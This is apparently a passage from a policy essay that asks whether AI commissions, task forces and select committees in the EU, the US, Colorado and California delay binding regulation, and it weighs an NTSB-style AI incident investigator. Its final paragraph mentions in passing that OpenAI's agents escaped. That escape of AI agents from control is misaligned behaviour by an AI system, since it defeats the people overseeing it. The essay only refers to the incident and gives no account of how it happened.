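California is also evidence against the claim that reform needs an incident, since SB 53 addresses a kind of catastrophe that nobody had suffered. The state lost a year and dropped several duties from the legislation, but the pressure for a binding rule continued. Wiener had kept a bill moving while the experts worked, so he could use their report within weeks of its release.

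### Europe's expert group and the charge of ethics washing

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. It asked the group for ethical guidelines and advice on policy and investment. The group's voluntary guidelines, published in April 2019, listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability.

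Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, criticised the guidelines that month in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to postpone or replace regulation. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the members and thought industry had far too much influence. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final text left it out. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

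Later events partly weaken Metzinger's criticism. In June 2019 the group advised the Commission to match regulation to risk, and the AI Act of 2024 does so. The Act's duties for high-risk systems cover several of the seven requirements, and its preamble cites the guidelines. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, though it exempts military systems.

The voluntary guidelines therefore didn't prevent a binding law, and the law's drafters drew on them. It is less clear whether the guidelines delayed the law. The Commission had no AI bill ready in 2018, so legislators had little to postpone. But the duties that most resemble the guidelines still did not apply at the end of 2026, because governments had agreed that year to delay the high-risk rules. Following those principles has been mostly optional for companies for more than seven years.

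### Three bodies in Washington

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence bill of August 2018. Its 15 members, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had to advise on how the United States should develop AI for national security. They sent Congress recommendations in stages, often with draft legislation, and issued their final report in March 2021. Congress put many of the recommendations into the annual defence bills.

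The defence bill for 2021 carried proposals from both the National Security Commission on AI and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. It made the Pentagon's AI centre answer directly to the deputy defence secretary and set up a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. These changes in law reorganised the government or committed it to spending, and hardly any placed safety duties on AI companies. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sat on the AI commission. Its method is worth copying, but its success is weak evidence that Congress would accept a commission's proposals for audits or fines.

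The Senate took a less formal approach. From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 guests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" in which they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence and left most legislation to the existing committees.

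The forums are probably the best AI example for people who think advisory bodies waste a policy window. ChatGPT had made AI a prominent issue, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had just proposed licences for advanced models, but the Senate's leaders spent the autumn holding forums. However, Republicans controlled the House, so a strict law was unlikely to pass anyway. Waiting for the roadmap also can't explain why the full Senate never voted on the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024, two months after the roadmap came out.

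The House appointed a bipartisan task force in February 2024, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its 24 members published 89 recommendations that December and favoured regulating AI step by step and sector by sector. Obernolte and Lieu introduced a follow-up bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, on 27 April 2026. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill had not yet had a committee markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it.

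After these bodies met, Congress passed one law that imposes duties on AI and internet companies, the Take It Down Act. The Senate roadmap had mentioned fake intimate images, but the victims' campaign and earlier bills on the subject deserve much more of the credit. The House task force may have had a slower influence, since its two leaders each sponsored one of the main safety bills of July 2026. But both had studied computing long before they joined the task force, so they might have written those bills anyway.

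### Colorado's task force came after the law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 but publicly stated his doubts about it, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. The act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature set up a task force to study changes to the act.

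In February 2025 the task force sorted the disputed points by how close its members were to agreement, and found firm disagreement on some. A bill to amend the act failed that May. In a special session in August, legislators again could not agree on the substance, so they delayed the act's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the original duties had applied, they replaced the act with the weaker law based on notices.

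The task force gave people a reason to treat the act as unfinished. But Polis had doubts about the act before the task force began, and companies had nearly two years to fight the law before it took effect and before anyone had benefited from it. SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.

| Body | Task | Appointed | Reported | Binding result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
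| EU High-Level Expert Group | Ethical guidelines and policy advice | June 2018 | April and June 2019 | Ideas used in the AI Act of 2024 |
| US National Security Commission on AI | AI for national security | August 2018 | In stages until March 2021 | Provisions in defence bills, mostly about the government |
| Senate AI Insight Forums | Inform senators about AI | September 2023 | May 2024 | None clearly due to the forums |
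| House AI task force | Recommend policy to Congress | February 2024 | December 2024 | Follow-up bill still in committee |
| Colorado task force | Suggest changes to the state's AI act | 2024 | February 2025 | Act delayed, then replaced |
| California working group | Advise on rules for frontier AI | September 2024 | June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |

California's advantage was that the official who had blocked the first bill had asked for the working group's advice and said he wanted a law. Speed doesn't explain these results, since the House task force took about as long as the working group.

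### New bodies in 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). In Tama's data, bodies created by the executive did better than congressional ones, but this president doesn't want binding safety rules. Clayton's force could help agencies use powers they already have, such as export controls, but only Congress can create new duties for developers.

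New York has a state commission studying how AI affects the workforce (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). A study of jobs is no good reason to postpone the RAISE Act, which is already law and deals with catastrophic risk. The commission is more likely to delay new rules on AI in the workplace, because legislators can reasonably say they are waiting for its findings.

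Australia's parliament has used hearings to examine OpenAI. Hearings can put a company's answers on the public record without a long wait for a report, and the legislators who ask the questions can also vote on any resulting bill. Hearings are less suited to working out technical rules. It is too early to say whether any of these three bodies has produced or prevented a binding rule.

The US House also has an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't compel a company to answer, but it could help Congress respond soon after an incident.

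### Would a six-month commission help Congress?

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. The commission would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would consider what the federal government should do, what duties AI developers and users should have, how companies and agencies should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent.

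Baird doesn't want Congress to wait for the commission's report before acting. She would immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review. That is a good answer to the claim that commissions delay action, if Congress takes those steps first. But the commission is much easier to agree on, and if Congress creates only that, her proposal could produce the delay she wants to avoid.

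Her historical examples give mixed support. One is the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, which got a middling score in Tama's interviews. Another is a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when Baird was its chief executive. Within six months, it produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and she says its ideas later passed into the 9/11 Commission's findings and into law. This shows that experts can draft a plan quickly, but the law did not pass until December 2004. The task force was also private, so it needed no act of Congress to begin.

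An AI commission could help legislators settle their dispute over state laws. But Baird's four questions cover most of AI policy, which is a weakness because narrow mandates have tended to work better. A commission would be more likely to finish on time with a usable text if it were asked only which state rules a federal law should displace and what outside auditors should check.

The president is a bigger obstacle. He could veto a bill to create the commission, just as he could veto a safety law. Congress could put the commission in a defence bill, as it did with the National Security Commission on AI, but he could still veto any law the commission recommended.

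The timetable is also tight. Baird wanted proposals ready for the new Congress by spring 2027. If that Congress created the commission in February and leaders took two months to appoint its members, a report due six months later would arrive in October. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act could be ready for a vote well before then, and the pending report would give its opponents a respectable reason to ask for a delay. To reduce that risk, committees could keep amending the bill while the commission worked and use its report for later changes, much as Wiener did in California.

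### A select or joint committee

A committee of legislators would be easier to create. The House can set up a select committee by its own vote, without the Senate or the president. A joint committee needs both chambers to agree, but not the president's signature. The president could still veto any bill that came out of either committee.

As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the idea.

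The committee leaders have a reasonable argument against a new panel as well as a selfish one. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are already before standing committees. A new panel could spend months holding hearings on questions those committees have already studied, then have to send its proposals back to them. But when several committees each control part of an issue, none of them has to take responsibility for passing a law. A single panel could also combine overlapping bills.

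The House select committee on competition with China helped produce a binding law even though it could not send bills to the floor. The House created it in 2023, and in March 2024 its leaders, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to force the sale of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee, a standing committee, approved the bill 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April. The bill could move that quickly because the standing committee cooperated. Both parties also already wanted to be tough on China, but they do not yet share that attitude toward AI developers.

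A select committee on AI that had to fight the standing committees would probably achieve much less. The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to concentrate oversight of homeland security in fewer committees, and Congress mostly ignored that advice, though it adopted many of the commission's other recommendations. If Jeffries wants a panel, he could give it a short deadline and include the chairs of the committees that would later handle its bills.

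### A permanent investigator

In a September 2026 Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena proposed a different kind of body, a federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board that would investigate serious AI incidents. They point out that no agency has both the authority and the expertise to establish what happened at Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their article.

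After a plane crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records, and the NTSB can question employees and hire outside experts. An AI investigator could similarly demand documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations in ways that companies might accept. An investigation would begin only after a defined trigger and cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies didn't face several investigations at once.

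A permanent agency is the least likely to delay legislation, though legislators could still wait for its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, but it can issue urgent recommendations before then. An AI investigator would need the same power, since a model may be obsolete by the time a final report appears.

The investigator would need a secure legal basis. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, also inspired by the NTSB, by executive order. In 2024 the board published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI investigator created by executive order could end the same way. A statute would make it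 harder to abolish, but the president could veto the bill.

The NTSB investigates accidents but can't order airlines to change anything. It sends recommendations to bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which can make binding rules, and the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days. The NTSB reports that recipients have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations. The figure for British public inquiries is about one in five. The two counts cover very different kinds of recommendation, but the gap probably exists partly because the NTSB's recommendations go to a regulator that has to respond.

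Frontier AI has no federal regulator of that kind. An investigator could tell Congress and the public why OpenAI's agents escaped, but companies could ignore its recommendations, and Congress has trouble passing AI laws. The investigator would be much more useful if the same statute gave an existing agency the power to turn the findings into rules and a deadline for deciding whether to do so.
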